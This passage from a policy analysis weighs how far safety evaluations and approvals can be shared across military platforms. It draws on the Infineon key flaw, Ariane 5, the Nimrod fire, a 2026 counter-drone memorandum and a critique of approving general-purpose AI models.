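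Certified products can also carry a serious flaw into many systems. In 2017 a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed that software on widely used Infineon security chips generated weak encryption keys. Laboratories had certified chips containing this software at level 5 or above, and the flaw had been present since at least 2012. It affected laptops, security tokens and several countries' identity cards. This is a real instance of the 20% case in the evaluator example.

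Estonia had about 750,000 affected identity cards. Its government learned of the flaw at the end of August and suspended the cards' digital certificates in early November. It didn't have to replace the cards, because their chips could also generate keys by a different method, and holders could switch to it through a remote update. This made the repair much faster. A force whose platforms all rely on one navigation program would likewise benefit from having an alternative already installed.

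### Reusable components in civil aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a part separately from its installation. For equipment such as a transponder, the FAA publishes a Technical Standard Order, which sets minimum performance. A manufacturer that meets the order may build and sell the part. The installer still needs approval for the particular aircraft and must show that the transponder works with that aircraft's antennas, power supply and other equipment.

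In 2004 the FAA described a similar procedure for reusable software, such as an operating system for flight computers. A developer first gets the software approved as part of a real aircraft project. For later projects, the developer states which objectives of the aviation software standard the existing evidence meets fully, partly or not at all, and discloses known problems and limits on use.

The current standard, DO-178C, has 71 objectives for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident. If, for instance, the existing evidence fully met 50 of them and partly met 15, the next aircraft's developers would still have to complete those 15 and meet the other 6. This is more precise than declaring the software approved, because the developers know which objectives remain.

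The procedure is good evidence that regulators can divide an approval this way, but it does not measure how many faults the division catches or misses. It also suits ordinary software better than learned models, because much of the evidence for a learned model consists of accuracy tests that the next aircraft's developers would have to repeat.

### Ariane 5 and the Nimrod

On June 4, 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. It reused navigation software that had worked on Ariane 4. An inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to a single calculation.

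The software converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. If the value had peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4, for example, it would have climbed towards 50,000 on Ariane 5, which is too large to store. The conversion failed and the navigation unit shut down. A backup unit with identical hardware and software had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then processed diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

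The calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Engineers had carried it over from Ariane 4, where it made an interrupted countdown easier to resume. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the navigation unit's requirements, and nobody tested the unit on that trajectory. The board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault.

Ariane 4's flights were evidence that the software worked, but only for the velocities Ariane 4 reached. A rule that required a new review only when the component changed would have allowed the software to be reused without one, because only the rocket had changed. An engineer could prevent such a failure by recording the range of inputs for which each component has been shown to work, then comparing that range with the new platform's.

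Approving each platform separately can also fail. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led an independent review, reported in 2009 that escaped fuel had probably reached a hot-air duct. Modifications made years apart, including the in-flight refuelling equipment, had created the danger.

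The Nimrod had its own safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence a few years before the accident, but it missed this danger. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, but gave the ministry the impression that it had finished the work. QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, did not examine the case properly. Haddon-Cave found that people assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a form-filling exercise.

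The accident is weak evidence against sharing itself, because the safety case covered only one type of aircraft. It is much stronger evidence that a safety case can be written without anyone doing the analysis it describes. Reuse can make this worse, because a second authority that receives a finished safety case has even less reason to do the analysis itself. Haddon-Cave wanted short, readable safety cases, written with the people who operate and maintain the aircraft.

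### The counter-drone memorandum

The US Department of Defense is now testing reuse on weapons. On September 28, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the use of counter-drone systems, which detect, jam, seize or shoot down drones. The memorandum's rules apply to counter-drone systems that use AI, though it is not specifically about AI.

The military services will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk", according to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that approvals for commanders who face the same threat must draw on existing documents from other services, commands and federal agencies. These documents can cover a component, a configuration, a use, a test result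 or a way of reducing a risk.

The memorandum also gives Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the department's counter-drone work, the task of storing this evidence: technical data, common hazard assessments and approved safeguards (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). If one base finds that a jammer disturbs its radios, other bases could learn of it from this store. Without it, the services would be like the ten evaluators who keep their findings apart.

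Other rules put pressure on officials to approve requests. An official who refuses one must give the task force written reasons. If an approval authority does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. Officials are to count delay as an operational risk and to issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests suggest that the danger is low or manageable. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version dated November 5 told officials to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The changes that Vincent describes concern how legal reviews are handled.

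Counting delay as a risk is reasonable, because a base without defences can lose aircraft or people while it waits. But that risk ends when the review does, whereas a fault that a hurried review misses can last as long as the weapon is in service. Unlike a permanent approval copied from base to base, a time-limited approval deals with this well if someone completes the testing before it expires.

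The hardest part of the safety rule is deciding what counts as a material change, which the announcement doesn't define. Officials can see a new radio or a retrained detection model in a list of parts, but a new location may not appear in any list. A jammer that is safe at a remote desert base could disturb navigation equipment at a base beside a civilian airport, even though the system, its settings and its task are the same. Ariane 5 failed because of this kind of change. The rule would cover such a change only if officials treat the surroundings as part of the use.

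Counter-drone lasers have already had problems because of where they were used. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in March that two incidents had closed airspace in Texas in February, and that lawmakers had criticised the department and other agencies for poor coordination.

On November 9 five federal departments agreed on a further check. The FAA will assess the safety of proposed counter-drone technologies for civilian aviation, recommend safeguards and be able to restrict airspace temporarily, according to MeriTalk's *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone Technology, Aviation Safety*. The agencies will also share test data. The FAA had already assessed the Department of Defense's counter-drone laser, and Hegseth cited that assessment as proof that such weapons can work safely alongside civilian flights.

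Together, the two policies resemble the aviation model: the services reuse each other's weapons safety evidence, and an outside authority examines the effect on airspace. Their results are still unknown. To judge them, the department would need to record how many reviews it skipped, how many faults appeared afterwards and how long each repair took to reach every base. If it counted only the days saved, the policies would look successful even if safety had declined.

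### Models without a defined use

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object to a more ambitious kind of sharing, in which an authority approves a general-purpose model before anyone has decided what it is for. They argue that such a model cannot meet the standards for defence systems. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and often criticises the industry.

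Their argument starts from how engineers traditionally establish safety. A society first decides how much risk it will tolerate from a technology. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people. Engineers then identify the hazards of a specific system and use a safety case to show that it stays below the limit in a defined environment. If a model has no defined use, engineers can't list its hazards or choose a limit, so they can't make a safety case for it.

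Khlaaf and Myers West give safety integrity levels, a scale for how reliably a safety function must work when needed, as an example of a limit. A level 1 function may fail between 1% and 10% of the time, and a level 4 function between 0.001% and 0.01%. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000 typical trials with no failures. Nobody knows what a typical trial is for a model that might translate intercepted calls, plan supply routes or rank targets.

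They compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against specific requirements and have no test for a "generic" vehicle. By the same reasoning, a good score on puzzles or exam questions is poor evidence that a model can help select targets. They also criticise red-teaming, which in AI usually means probing a model for harmful answers, because testers don't know which answers would be dangerous without a defined use. For example, a wrong place name that would be a nuisance in a press summary could be fatal in a strike request.

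Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of redefining terms such as "safety case" and of using the idea of an arms race with China to justify weaker standards. They argue that engineers should estimate the risks and democratic institutions should decide which are acceptable. They reject average human performance as a standard because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do.

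Their central argument is sound, and it fits the radar experiments, in which even a model built only for radar images failed in new terrain. It limits what evaluators can conclude from a shared evaluation, but such an evaluation is still useful. Evaluators can trace a model's training data, check its files for tampering and search for backdoors before anyone knows how a force will use it. They can also warn every later user about any failure they find. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that applying systematic safety methods to general evaluations can be constructive.

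Some of the paper's claims are stronger than its argument needs. For example, it says that deep neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, which is hard to defend as a general rule. Even if a model often copes with unfamiliar tasks, a commander still needs evidence that it will cope with a particular one. The paper also reports no experiment of its own, so it does not measure how many failures the established standards would prevent.

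Applying those standards strictly could rule out most military uses of foundation models, because engineers can't inspect a model's weights as they inspect ordinary code. Some critics would welcome this. The AI Now Institute argues that the lack of evidence supports a moratorium on military AI until rigorous evaluation gives enough assurance. Officials who believe an enemy will use such models anyway would see a moratorium as a risk in itself. Better safety engineering can't settle that disagreement, because the two sides differ on which risk is more acceptable.

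### Shared evidence, separate approval

In a combined design, authorities share the evidence about a component but approve each use separately, which avoids the main fault of general approval. A common file for each component would record its exact version, the origin of its training data, its test conditions, its known failures and every platform that carries it. Each platform's authority would use the file to decide what it still needs to test. When the vehicle detector is moved from a drone to a truck, for example, the truck's authority can reuse the security scans but has to repeat the accuracy tests.

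The likely savings depend on how much of the evaluation work is on the component itself. Suppose it costs $6 million to evaluate a component and $4 million to evaluate how it works on one platform. The component has a flaw, and each of ten platforms also has a fault of its own. In each evaluation, the evaluators have an 80% chance of finding the problem they are looking for. When they miss the component's flaw, half the time it is because of a blind spot that all evaluators share.

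| Approach | Cost | Chance that all ten keep the component's flaw | Average number with the component's flaw | Average number with their own fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared evaluation of the component only | $6 million | 20% | 2 | 10 |
| Ten full evaluations, findings kept apart | $100 million | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| Ten full evaluations, findings pooled | $100 million | 10% | 1 | 2 |
| Two shared evaluations of the component and ten of the platforms | $52 million | 11% | 1.1 | 2 |

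The combined design in the last row does almost as well as ten full evaluations with pooled findings, at about half the cost. One shared evaluation is far cheaper but finds none of the faults specific to individual platforms.

However, if the component accounts for only $1 million of each $10 million evaluation, the combined design costs $92 million and saves 8%. Learned detectors may be closer to this case, because their accuracy depends heavily on the platform and its surroundings. Encryption software and satellite receivers are probably closer to the first case, so an authority should not promise the same savings for every component.

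The design also needs a clear rule for when to repeat an approval. Lugo and Davis found that the department's main software acquisition rules give weak or no direction on when to retrain a model, how to trace its versions and how to manage declining performance. Some of this guidance exists in supplementary documents, so programme offices interpret it differently. One office might treat a retrained model as a new component and another as a routine update. Lugo and Davis recommend an AI variant of the software process that builds these controls into the documents programmes must already produce.

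A measurable trigger for retesting would leave less to interpretation than a phrase such as "material change". An authority could require new tests when the model's weights change, when a camera points down at an angle outside the tested range, or when the share of real targets among the objects in its view falls by half. Engineers can check such limits automatically, but they can set them only for conditions they have thought of, and nobody thought to limit the use of the drone boats' distance rule under tow. Someone who knows the platform therefore still has to ask what is new about each use.

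The people who give the separate approvals may stop asking that question. Officials are more willing to sign when they receive a thick file from a respected evaluator, just as the West Point cadets followed an adviser more readily after hearing that it had been extensively tested. An authority could check for this by occasionally planting a mismatch in a file, such as a test record from the wrong camera, and counting how many officials notice it before they approve the system.
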